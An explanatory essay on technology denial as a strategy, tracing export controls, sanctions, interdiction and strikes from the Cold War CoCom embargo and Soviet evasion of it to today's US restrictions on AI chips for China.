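# Technology denial from the Cold War to AI chips: when it bought safety and when it hardened rivalry

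## What is technology denial, and how could it change the danger between rivals?

Technology denial is any effort to keep a state from acquiring a capability by cutting off goods, knowledge or help, or by destroying what it has built. States have used it against rivals, and occasionally against allies, since the early Cold War. The United States and its partners withheld advanced equipment from the Soviet bloc, exporters of nuclear technology have agreed on what not to sell, and Israel has bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. The historians Krige and Daniels (2023), in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, describe the chip restrictions as a strategy of technology denial and trace many of their features to the 1940s.

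Governments usually deny technology to a rival for safety. They fear that a rival with a certain weapon, or with the machines to make it, will be more likely to fight or will do more harm if it does. Strategic danger means the likelihood and severity of war, weapons use or other large-scale harm between rival states. Keeping goods out of a country does not necessarily reduce this danger, since a fully effective control could still leave two states closer to war. Even a control that lets some goods through could delay a rival by a few years, which diplomats could use to reduce the danger.

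### The instruments, in order of force

The mildest instrument is the licence. A government publishes a control list of goods and knowledge that exporters may not send abroad without permission. CoCom, the committee through which Western states restricted exports to the communist states from 1949 to 1994, used shared lists of this kind. The present US list has ten categories, ranging from nuclear items through electronics and computers to propulsion systems and space vehicles, according to the University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items*. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item's classification, the country of destination, and who will use the item for what, according to *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that issues the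 licences. Licensing also covers technical help. The 2022 chip rules restrict the help that American engineers may give to advanced Chinese chip plants because, as Krige and Daniels point out, much of the skill in complex manufacturing travels with the people who have it.

A re-export control requires a third country to get the original supplier's permission before passing goods on, because a licence would do little if the first buyer could freely resell them. Under US rules, an American item stays subject to US controls however many times it changes hands. The rules also cover foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, and some that foreign firms make with American technology.

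Withdrawal of aid means that a supplier stops helping a programme it had been supporting directly with engineers, drawings or materials. Britain and China each lost an ally's nuclear help this way. Iraq lost French help too. France had been a critical supplier to Iraq's nuclear programme but refused to continue after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in 1981, as *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) recounts.

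Sanctions reach beyond technology and can cover imports and financial dealings as well as exports. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) reflects this difference by assigning sanctions to the Treasury. Their purpose often differs too. *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* (Kline and Hwang, 2021) summarises the historian Tor Egil Førland's distinction between sanctions, which try to coerce a government into changing its conduct, and economic warfare, which tries to limit its military strength whatever it decides. Førland classes CoCom as economic warfare. One measure may serve both purposes, which makes it hard to tell what would count as success. In the best-known tally of sanctions, Hufbauer and colleagues found at least partial success in 34 percent of 174 cases from the First World War to 2000, with better results for narrow aims than for regime change or military purposes.

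Interdiction means stopping a shipment on its way. Members of the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003, undertake in its *Statement of Interdiction Principles* to board and search ships that they reasonably suspect of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related materials, and to seize such cargo where their laws allow. In December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, which was carrying 15 Scud-like missiles from North Korea to Yemen, but had to let it go because neither Spain nor the United States had legal grounds to take the cargo. An interdiction succeeded ten months later, when officials searched the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts for Libya, in the Italian port of Taranto. Both cases come from the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018).

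Sabotage destroys or disables equipment without an open attack by a state's own forces. Norwegian resistance fighters, with Allied support, attacked the heavy-water plant at Vemork in 1942–43 to keep its output from the German nuclear programme, and saboteurs much later tampered with the software that ran Iran's centrifuges. Bombing is the most extreme form of technology denial. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime raids delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

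### Why some technologies are harder to deny than others

Most of what states try to withhold also has ordinary uses. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (Export Administration Regulations) calls an item dual-use if it has civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. The people who write control lists must therefore either cover everything of military value, which would restrict a large part of modern industry, or keep the list short and let some military use through.

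Another factor is foreign availability, which is whether the target can buy an equivalent from a supplier outside the controls. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 768.1 Introduction*, the item must be available in fact, from a non-US source, in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective, and of comparable quality. For a country under controls, "sufficient" means enough for its military needs, so a foreign producer too small to serve the whole civilian market can still defeat a control. The president may keep the restriction anyway on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the other supplier's government to cut off that supply, and those negotiations can fail. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, found that the usual tools left the trade of what he called secondary suppliers, above all Russia, China and North Korea, largely unaffected.

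The value of an import also depends on absorption, a country's ability to use, copy and improve acquired technology. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) dispute, at least for modern weapons, many scholars' assumption that latecomers enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" because copying costs less than inventing. Imperial Germany could build a match for the British battleship *Dreadnought*, whereas China, when they wrote, was still struggling to bring its jet fighters up to American standards. They attribute the difference to the growing complexity of the technology. If they are right, a stolen drawing or a single imported machine helps a country less than exporters tend to fear, and denial sometimes gets credit for a delay that the target's own weaknesses would have caused anyway.

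### Uranium enrichment and centrifuges

Several of the most important cases involve uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while bombs use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. The usual machine is the gas centrifuge, a hollow cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed. The slightly heavier isotope presses towards the wall, so operators can draw off gas richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge processes little gas and enriches it only slightly, so engineers connect many of them into a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the flow.

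A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can quickly switch to making uranium for bombs. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, explain that operators can feed the plant's low-enriched product back into it and begin making weapons-usable uranium within days. A plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could produce material for dozens of weapons a year. Centrifuge plants are also easy to hide. They draw about as much power per square metre as a food-services building, while the older gaseous-diffusion plants draw some sixty times as much, and they leak so little gas that nobody can detect it from more than a few kilometres away. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes from the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s machine without foreign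 help or controllable materials. On that view, denial by itself has a limited future in this field, and policy has to deal with why states want the bomb.

### How denial can lower the danger

The clearest benefit of technology denial is delay. Kline and Hwang, after surveying decades of literature, call export controls "a delaying measure, not a permanent solution", since a determined state can eventually get the technology through spies and front companies. A delay is worth having if something useful happens in the meantime, such as a settlement, a change of government or a better defence.

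Denial also makes a weapons project more expensive. Smuggled parts cost more than legally bought ones, and making parts domestically usually takes even more money and skilled people. Some leaders will decide the project is no longer worth it. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, thinks this is most likely when a programme is young, with little invested in it and few officials whose careers depend on it. Leaders who continue may end up with fewer or less reliable weapons.

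Finally, a supplier can bargain by offering to restore what it has withheld. Miller (2019), writing for the Center for a New American Security, stresses that sanctions relief must be prompt and meaningful once a deal is made. A target that expects the restrictions to stay whatever it does has no reason to make concessions.

### How denial can raise it

A state that cannot buy a technology may start an independent programme to make what it could once buy or was once given. Iraq after 1981 is the standard cautionary example. According to Braut-Hegghammer, the Osirak reactor was meant to build know-how, not to make plutonium for weapons. In her account, Israel's raid on it set off a far more focused effort to get the bomb, and Iraq was on the threshold when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted that effort. She suspects that an attack may discourage a state that is just starting a programme, have mixed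 results against one that is partway through, and speed up one that already masters the whole fuel cycle.

Once the independent programme works, the supplier loses its leverage, because a state that no longer buys has no reason to fear a cutoff in sales. The supplier also loses information, because outsiders learn something of what a country is doing from its orders, visiting engineers and inspected reactors. Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that a civil nuclear programme makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect. Bombing makes detection harder if it drives the work underground, and Braut-Hegghammer adds that it may leave the outside world with a false sense of security.

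The target can also retaliate, by withholding its own goods or by force, and it may come to think that it should fight soon. Kline and Hwang summarise two theories that have opposite implications for whether denial makes war more likely. McCormack and Pascoe argue that sanctions can prevent wars by keeping the target from growing stronger, which gives its rival less reason to attack before the balance shifts. Dale Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only while both sides expect it to continue, and that a state which expects to be cut off and left vulnerable has an incentive to go to war. In both theories, a state is tempted to fight because it fears its position will be worse later. Denial may reduce this fear in the state that imposes it and create it in the target, and no general theory settles which effect is larger.

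Technology denial also strains alliances. Controls work only if all producers comply, so the state that wants them has to press its allies to give up sales. In 1984 an internal memo at the British computer maker ICL complained of American "technological imperialism" and suggested that controls imposed in the name of security were protecting American firms' lead.

### Five questions, and an invented example

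A plain verdict of success or failure misses much of this. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, makes a similar complaint about the study of efforts to stop nuclear programmes, and weighs the inadvertent risks of a policy along with its chance of success. Five questions bring out what matters in any case of denial:

1. How much time did the denying state gain?
2. What did it use the time for?
3. What did the target learn to make for itself?
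4. What influence and information did the supplier lose?
5. How did the target's conduct change?

Suppose a rival would reach some military capability in year 8 if it could import what it needs, and in year 12 if it could not. The supplier cuts off exports, expecting to gain four years. The rival, alarmed, doubles its budget and gets there in year 10, so the supplier gains only two years.

If the rival's original budget was one unit a year, importing would have cost it 8 units, and the route it took cost 20. The supplier may welcome that if the extra 12 units would otherwise have gone on other weapons. But the rival now also has factories and trained engineers, and can build more without anyone's permission. The supplier has lost ten years of sales, the ability to threaten to stop them, and whatever its salesmen and engineers used to see. Suppose also that the rival would have had the next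 version of the weapon in year 16 if it had kept importing, but its new industry delivers it in year 14. The supplier then loses the two years it gained on the first weapon. Braut-Hegghammer asks about air raids, "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" The same question applies here, because whether denial was worthwhile depends heavily on what the supplier did with years 8 to 10.

### Why the gain is so hard to measure

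In the invented case the reader knows all three dates, but a historian would see only the last, year 10, and would have to estimate the others. The same historical record could fit either of two scenarios. If trouble absorbing the technology would have kept the rival waiting until year 10 even with imports, denial gained nothing and the supplier still bore all its drawbacks. If the rival was going to double its budget anyway, and with imports would have finished in year 6, denial gained four years.

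Studies of actual cases can understate how well denial works, because governments aim it mostly at the states that want the technology most and are least likely to give way. *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy* (Nooruddin, 2002) uses a statistical model to show that how governments come to impose sanctions is linked to whether those sanctions succeed, so studying only imposed sanctions is misleading. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) applies this idea to nuclear weapons. It argues that since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way, but the threat of them has deterred other states from starting. This argument is serious but difficult to check, because a state that never began may have feared sanctions or may never have much wanted the bomb.

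Secrecy makes matters worse. Outsiders revealed Iran's centrifuge programme in August 2002, after it had been running for more than 15 years. In the 1991 war, the United States and its allies did not know which nuclear plants Iraq had or where they all were. The denying side keeps secrets too. American officials credited the Proliferation Security Initiative with 11 interdictions in nine months, then with roughly two dozen in a year. But the Congressional Research Service notes that these might have happened without the initiative, and that a rising count could equally reflect better intelligence or more smuggling.

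## How did the CoCom embargo work, and how was it evaded?

CoCom operated for about 45 years, mostly in secret. Its members signed no treaty, never published the embargo list and probably never put their basic understanding in writing, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. With more publicity, some European governments might have had to leave because of pressure at home or conflicts with their own laws. Researchers have pieced together how the committee worked from national control lists, interviews and officials' testimony to Congress.

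### The law and the committee

The American side of the system began with the Export Control Act of 1949, which let the government restrict peacetime exports for national security, for foreign policy, or because goods were short after the war. Marks, in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, calls the act the cornerstone of modern US export control. Controls imposed for foreign policy reasons later caused much of the trouble with allies.

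The controls could work only if other suppliers cooperated, so American, British and French officials approached other governments. The committee opened in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members and had fifteen by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s. A related committee ran a stricter embargo on China until 1957.

Several European governments doubted that the embargo was wise or even legal, but they could hardly afford to refuse. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. Congress later passed the Battle Act, which threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist states, but no president ever carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and this source of American influence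 was disappearing. The allies stayed in CoCom anyway. Officials in Bonn and Paris complained to the Office of Technology Assessment about delays and American high-handedness, but none questioned the need to keep military technology from the Soviet Union.

### The lists, and the path of a computer sale

The committee kept three lists. The munitions list covered weapons and other military goods, and the atomic energy list covered reactors, their components and sources of fissionable material. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. They could sell some of these goods only with special permission and others only up to a fixed quantity. They could sell the rest without these limits if they monitored how the buyer used the goods and reported the sale.

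Suppose an American manufacturer wanted to sell a large computer to a civilian agency in Moscow in 1977. The computer was on the embargo list, so the sale needed an exception. The application went to the State Department, which consulted the Defense, Commerce, Energy and Treasury departments, with the CIA advising. Officials looked at how powerful the machine was, who would use it and for what, and whether the buyer could get one outside CoCom. If they disagreed, the case went up to more senior officials, and it could go up twice.

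If the US government supported the sale, its delegation put the request to the committee in Paris, which met every week. Each of the other governments then reviewed it separately. The smaller ones often lacked technical experts and asked their industry for advice, which raised suspicions that companies were learning about their competitors' business. The rules called for an answer within 18 days but allowed extensions. A government could ask for conditions, such as a less powerful model or limits on who used it, and a single objection was enough to block the sale. The Paris stage added an average of 40 days to most American cases.

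A West German firm would have started in Bonn instead. To resell an American computer, it would also have needed a US re-export licence, and Washington was the slowest of the capitals. The Americans could be unpredictable too. In July 1978 President Carter blocked the US company Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He changed his mind in April 1979, but the contract went to a French firm.

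Most requests for exceptions succeeded. Members considered 1,380 in 1974 and rejected 12. In 1977 they considered 1,087 and rejected 31, and the United States objected to all but one of those 31. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of CoCom with current controls on China, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) write that exceptions ran into the thousands annually during détente, the easing of US–Soviet tension in the 1970s. That seems too high, because the busiest year in the Office of Technology Assessment's figures for 1974 to 1977 was 1975, with 1,798 requests and 1,646 approvals. The value of approved exceptions did grow, from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers usually made up more than half of it. The United States argued hardest for a strict embargo but made about half of the requests, probably because its firms led the world in computers.

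Governments often kept their most awkward cases away from the committee, so a high approval rate does not necessarily mean that it was lax. Britain, for example, first raised its plan to sell Harrier jets to China directly with other governments. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the members agreed to allow no more exceptions for the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies' 1987 expert panel report, *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. Requests to sell to China continued, most of them from the United States, and in 1985 the members agreed to handle them faster.

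### Why the controls kept spreading

The embargo list was longest during the Korean War. It grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, then fell to 149 by March 1976. But a shorter list did not necessarily mean a narrower embargo, because one item could cover a single machine or a whole class of electronics. From the late 1970s, American officials tried to control much more of what Soviet civilian industry bought.

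CoCom had a problem because nobody could cleanly separate the Soviet civilian economy from the military one. Western firms had sold more than $1.5 billion of equipment to the Kama truck plant, nominally a civilian project, and Soviet troops then drove Kama trucks in Afghanistan. The CIA described the case in an April 1982 report, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982).

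The Bucy Report of 1976, by a Defense Department task force under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, argued that officials were controlling products when they should have been controlling the "specific know-how required to define a product that fulfills a need" and then to design and manufacture it. The argument has merit, because a country that learns to make computers can equip its whole army instead of gaining a single machine. The National Academies chapter *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* makes a similar point about chips. Copying a captured chip rarely works because the manufacturing process is the hard part, whereas a few key machine tools can produce other equipment in quantity.

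The Defense Department used the Bucy report to draw up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, including software, sensors and computer networking. Bucy's approach could have produced a short list of critical processes, but know-how is even harder than hardware to sort into civilian and military kinds. His group even thought ordinary commercial computers were worth controlling, because their wide use would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. The same argument could extend to many other civilian goods, and it is hard to see a clear limit to it.

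Presidents also used the controls to serve foreign policy, a power that a 1979 law confirmed. Carter and Reagan restricted exports over the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. At other times, State Department officials wanted to loosen controls to encourage arms agreements. Companies complained that this "light switch" diplomacy made it hard to sign contracts with confidence. The allies had agreed to withhold military technology, but many did not think this obliged them to punish Soviet conduct. Labbé and van Ham explain in *West European Approach Towards COCOM* that West European governments saw trade with the East as normal and even desirable, and firmly opposed turning CoCom into a foreign policy tool.

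Congress pushed in the same direction. Opponents of détente looked for Western equipment in Soviet hands and publicised what they found. Officials therefore risked a scandal if they approved the wrong machine, but mainly a complaint from the seller if they refused a harmless sale. In the 1980s the Defense Department was still defending controls on personal computers that, as the *Economist* noted, "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places".

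Because of the unanimity rule, a single government could keep an outdated control on the list. The National Academies panel warned that the other members would then support the control in name only and enforce it poorly. Members took ten years to agree on which computers to decontrol. In the mid-1980s they finally removed the less powerful ones from the list and added some machine tools, robotics, software and semiconductor manufacturing equipment.

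### How the Soviet Union got round it

The KGB set up Directorate T in 1963 to acquire Western equipment and technology. By the early 1980s, according to Lind and Mastanduno, about a thousand KGB officers worldwide were working on this, including a hundred in Tokyo. Another sixty agents worked from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley, collecting chips and chip designs.

The fullest account of the Soviet side is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which drew heavily on documents that a KGB officer had passed to the French. It names no author, but Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted that his agency had a part in it. He wrote in a covering note, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, that the graphics and style might look familiar.

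In its description, Soviet weapons designers told the Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated all weapons development, what they wanted, and the commission compiled lists of requests. Each request described the item and named the ministry that wanted it, and often gave a maximum price and a likely source. The commission then assigned it to the KGB, the GRU (Soviet military intelligence), another Soviet agency or an East European intelligence service. One request from the 1970s asked the KGB for technical documents on the IBM 370, which Soviet engineers were copying for their own Ryad computers. In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year for Western hardware and documents, and collectors met about a third of them. The commission set aside about half a billion rubles a year for this collection.

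These requests were mostly for single examples to study or copy. The foreign trade ministry and the intelligence services ran another programme to buy machines in bulk for Soviet production lines. Soviet buyers acquired more than 2,500 pieces of equipment for making microelectronics between the early 1970s and the early 1980s.

The report may overstate Soviet gains, because Soviet collectors had good reason to exaggerate their successes to their superiors, and American officials who wanted tighter controls had little reason to correct them. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, presented it as evidence that the West was subsidising the Soviet military build-up. But its figure of 5,000 Soviet projects a year that benefited from Western technology covers very different kinds of gain. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the Soviets had skipped or greatly shortened stages of research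 in 27 percent of them, while 66 percent showed only the vaguer gain of higher "technical levels". The collection system was also less orderly than the Pentagon's charts suggest. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, report from Soviet archives that agencies often bid against each other, so a truck factory, the state tourist company and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all want the same IBM computer.

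Another much-quoted figure comes from John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, who said in 1982 that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western items in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. He included material that intelligence officers had collected openly, so less than 75 percent was stolen. His figure is also of little use for judging how well the embargo worked, because it does not separate smuggling, which export controls are meant to stop, from espionage, which they cannot stop. For example, William Bell, an American radar engineer, sold more than twenty highly classified reports to a Polish intelligence officer who posed as an executive of a Polish-owned company in Illinois.

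Smugglers usually used a front company to buy controlled goods in the West as if for its own use. The company then shipped the goods to another country, often to another front company, and they might change hands several times before they went east. There were few customs officers, and they rarely opened sealed goods in transit without strong evidence of a crime. Richard Mueller, a West German, reportedly had more than 75 front companies at one point. In 1983 his companies in South Africa and West Germany bought seven large VAX computers in the United States. Soviet engineers could have used them to design chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some got through.

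Soviet buyers could also buy goods legally and then break their promises about how they would use them. They bought two huge floating dry docks from the West, supposedly for civilian ships, and gave them to the navy. Other purchases required no deception because Western governments had approved them. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which missile guidance systems need.

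### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The most notorious violation came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls for them, and the Japanese trading house Itochu also took part. CoCom rules clearly forbade the sale. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet approaches but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar machines.

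According to Galeev and Sastry, the Japanese trade ministry registered the machines as older models that were not on the CoCom lists, and the Norwegian trade ministry recorded its country's part of the order as spare parts for a civilian plant. The suppliers could therefore send the equipment to the Soviet Union without the usual detour through third countries, and they kept updating the software there from 1982 to 1984.

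The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where workers used them to make submarine propellers. A propeller is noisy partly because bubbles form on the blades and collapse, and more accurately shaped blades produce fewer of them. NATO tracked Soviet submarines by listening for them, so quieter propellers made them harder to track.

The affair became public in 1987, and members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers on the steps of the Capitol. According to Marks, the law that Congress passed in 1988 barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from exporting to the United States for three years. It also barred both companies, along with Toshiba Machine's parent company, Toshiba, from US government business for the same period. Galeev and Sastry write that the United States banned all imports of Toshiba products, but the law was narrower than that. The response was still unusually harsh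 compared with the VAX case, which had produced nothing like it, and Galeev and Sastry think American fear of Japanese competition was part of the reason.

The sale probably sped up Soviet efforts to make submarines quieter, but nobody outside the two navies could say by how much. Marks mentions an estimate that new tracking equipment could cost the Pentagon as much as $8 billion. Lind and Mastanduno write in one place that the submarines became harder to track and in another that NATO's sensors could no longer track them at all. There are good reasons to doubt the stronger claim. The French machines had come first, and the CIA's report of April 1982 already listed tools for cutting large ship-propulsion gears among Soviet acquisitions. Gears and pumps also make noise, so better propellers can explain only part of any improvement. Soviet designers had also begun to quiet their submarines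 before the Toshiba machines arrived. They may have learned from John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for the KGB until 1985, how easily the US Navy was finding the submarines.

### The pipeline quarrel

Toshiba and Kongsberg had broken a rule that their own governments accepted, but in 1982 the United States had tried to punish European firms for carrying out contracts that CoCom allowed. Several West European countries were helping the Soviet Union build a pipeline to bring them Siberian gas. American officials disliked the project, and when Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned US companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that made such equipment under American licences. This meant that a European manufacturer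 could break US law by delivering a turbine it had built in Europe.

The sanctions infuriated European governments, even Reagan's closest ally. Margaret Thatcher, whose country stood to lose jobs, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister said the sanctions might come to be seen as "the beginning of the end of the Atlantic Alliance". European governments told their companies to ignore the Americans and honour their contracts, and the sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union. Reagan lifted them in November 1982, and the allies agreed to strengthen their controls on strategic technology.

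CoCom survived the quarrel. Its members had held their first ministerial meeting in 25 years in January 1982, and they held two more by 1985 and gave it more staff and a group of military advisers. The National Academies panel found that no ally seriously disputed the military case for controls, but the allies resented American claims of jurisdiction over their companies. Britain had a law to block such claims, and in 1986 the European Parliament urged other countries to copy it. Many foreign firms ignored the US re-export rules, especially when a product contained only a few American parts.

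### After the Cold War

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1996 a larger group, which included Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement. It has a common control list for conventional weapons and dual-use goods but no named target country. Members tell one another about certain sales, but each decides for itself what to export, so no government can veto another's sale as it could in CoCom. That suited a time when the main worries were states such as Iran and North Korea. It has worked less well since relations between Russia and the West broke down. Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has obstructed updates to the list and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence.

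## Did CoCom hold back Soviet military power?

By the 1980s almost everyone who studied the matter agreed that the Soviet Union was years behind the West in computers and microelectronics. They disagreed about how many years, and even more about whether the embargo was a major cause.

### How far behind?

Only one of the well-known estimates suggests that the controls helped. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that in 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export control work, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. This estimate is weaker than it sounds, because "contributed to" could mean most of those years or only a few months, and because Mountain was judging his own programme.

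The other figures in the table below measure the gap regardless of its cause. The Defense Department worked from the Farewell documents, KGB papers it had received through the French. The 1983 figures are the joint view of the American intelligence agencies, which the CIA later released in its *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*. Merton describes the CIA's 1986 report on semiconductors in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. The National Academies panel of 1987 used both secret intelligence and published sources. The last figure comes from a study of computer exports by the National Research Council, the academies' operating arm. Reppert (1988) summarised that study for the Associated Press in *Panel Urges More Flexible Controls On Computer Exports*.

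| Estimate | Field | Soviet lag | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain (1978), in *Hard Then, Harder Now* | Electronics | 2–5 years | A lead to which controls contributed |
| Defense Department (mid-1980s), in *Hard Then, Harder Now* | Microelectronics | 10–12 years in the mid-1970s, 4–6 in the mid-1980s | The gap |
| US intelligence agencies (1983), in CIA release | Technology for future weapons | About 5 years, up to 15 in parts of computing | The gap |
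| CIA (1986), in Merton | Semiconductor industry | 8–9 years | The gap, with controls "possibly" a factor |
| National Academies (1987) | Most dual-use technology | 5–10 years | The gap |
| National Research Council (1988), in Reppert | Many computer technologies | 5–10 years | The gap |

These figures are hard to reconcile. The Defense Department thought the Soviet Union had halved the gap in a decade, while the National Academies panel saw no sign that it was catching up. The CIA's figure for semiconductors in 1986 is nearly double the Defense Department's for about the same date.

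Some of the disagreement probably comes from counting different things, since a laboratory may produce a few good chips years before a factory can mass-produce them. In the summer of 1988, visiting Soviet designers said they were only then working on prototypes of 32-bit microprocessors and expected mass production in two years. American firms had been making such chips since 1984, according to *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology* (Markoff, 1988). By the designers' forecast, Soviet factories were about six years behind.

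A gap of six or eight years is weak evidence of the embargo's effect, because nobody knows how far behind the Soviet Union would have been without it.

### The attempt to count the benefits

The National Academies panel could find no estimate it trusted of what the controls had achieved. In *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of its 1987 report, it found a "compelling justification" for controls but concluded that their benefits and costs could not be compared in strictly quantitative terms.

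The National Academies panel explained that part of the expected benefit was making Soviet researchers waste money on dead ends that Western results would have let them avoid. A 1985 study for the Defense Department tried to estimate the benefit in dollars. Its sample consisted mainly of rejected applications to export directly to the Soviet bloc. From about 2,000 applications, military and technical experts picked 79 that involved important technology the Soviets could have copied. They estimated that approving these would have saved the Soviet Union between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over 13 years, and that the United States and NATO would have had to spend slightly more than that to compensate.

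The panel had good reasons to doubt these figures. The experts had not checked whether the Soviets had obtained the same technology elsewhere, or whether they could have used it. The experts also assumed that refusing a licence kept the Soviets from getting the technology. The panel asked the Defense Department for the underlying data but never received it.

The study suggests that most of the benefit came from a small range of goods, because the experts thought only about 4 percent of the applications mattered much. Officials spread their effort far more widely. An American customs officer abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs." The panel estimated that as much as half of the non-military manufactured goods the United States exported in 1985 needed some kind of validated licence.

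There was also indirect evidence that the controls had some effect. Intelligence sources estimated that Soviet buyers paid at least twice the market price for smuggled dual-use technology. Merton adds that Moscow lobbied hard against the embargo, which it would have had little reason to do if the embargo were harmless. But about 70 percent of the Western items that Soviet collectors obtained were under some form of control, and the share was the same in the early 1980s as in the late 1970s, when the rules were looser. The National Academies panel inferred that controls slowed Soviet buyers and raised their costs but rarely stopped them. Nobody knew how much the delays had set back actual weapons.

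The panel's members nevertheless agreed unanimously that the West needed controls, provided that other suppliers took part. They also acknowledged in *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* that Soviet technology, despite its problems, had successfully supported the country's military objectives. The case for the controls therefore rested on judgement, as the panel admitted.

### The rival explanation

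Most analysts blamed the lag mainly on how poorly the Soviet economy absorbed foreign technology. The economist Philip Hanson found this problem in the Soviet chemical industry, which imported a great deal of Western equipment. The imports left the industry dependent on further imports, and managers were reluctant to work anything out for themselves. At one plant, they made the British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise.

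Photocopiers are another example. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 of them, but a 1975 survey found that 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. The reasons were partly economic, since a factory manager who stopped production to install new equipment might miss his quota and gained little if the equipment worked. Officials also worried that computers could help people organise against the state and loosen its control of information, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*.

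The most damaging Soviet mistake may have been basing the Ryad computers on IBM's System/360, a family of compatible machines introduced in 1964. In 1970 the government ordered a 260 percent increase in computer production over five years, which Soviet industry could not achieve. Détente seemed to offer a solution because Western firms were willing to sell. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023) describes how the government bought what it could and dropped most independent computer development.

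Copying saved the cost of design but left Soviet engineers behind. By the time they had reproduced a machine and equipped a factory to build it, Western firms had moved on to newer ones. The same thing happened with chips. A Soviet copy of Intel's 8080A processor even used the American part number, but each new generation was harder to copy, so the Office of the Secretary of Defense expected the overall gap in microelectronics to widen.

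The United States loosened its controls in 1969 and tightened them again about ten years later, which allows a rough test of the two explanations. If the controls had been the main cause of the gap, it should have narrowed in between. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, point out that it did not close, and they blame Soviet failings at home. The test is rough because President Nixon's 1974 rules still kept the most powerful computers out of Soviet hands during détente, and because the gap in microelectronics did narrow, according to the Defense Department's figures.

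If poor absorption was the main problem, the embargo made little difference to Soviet civilian industry, which could not have done much with more imports anyway. The Soviet economy left its photocopiers idle, so a few thousand more computers were unlikely to transform it.

The argument is much weaker for the armed forces. Military projects got priority for scientists, equipment and money, and they made good use of them. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years in developing a radar. The documents came from espionage rather than trade, but the case shows that Soviet weapons designers could absorb foreign technology.

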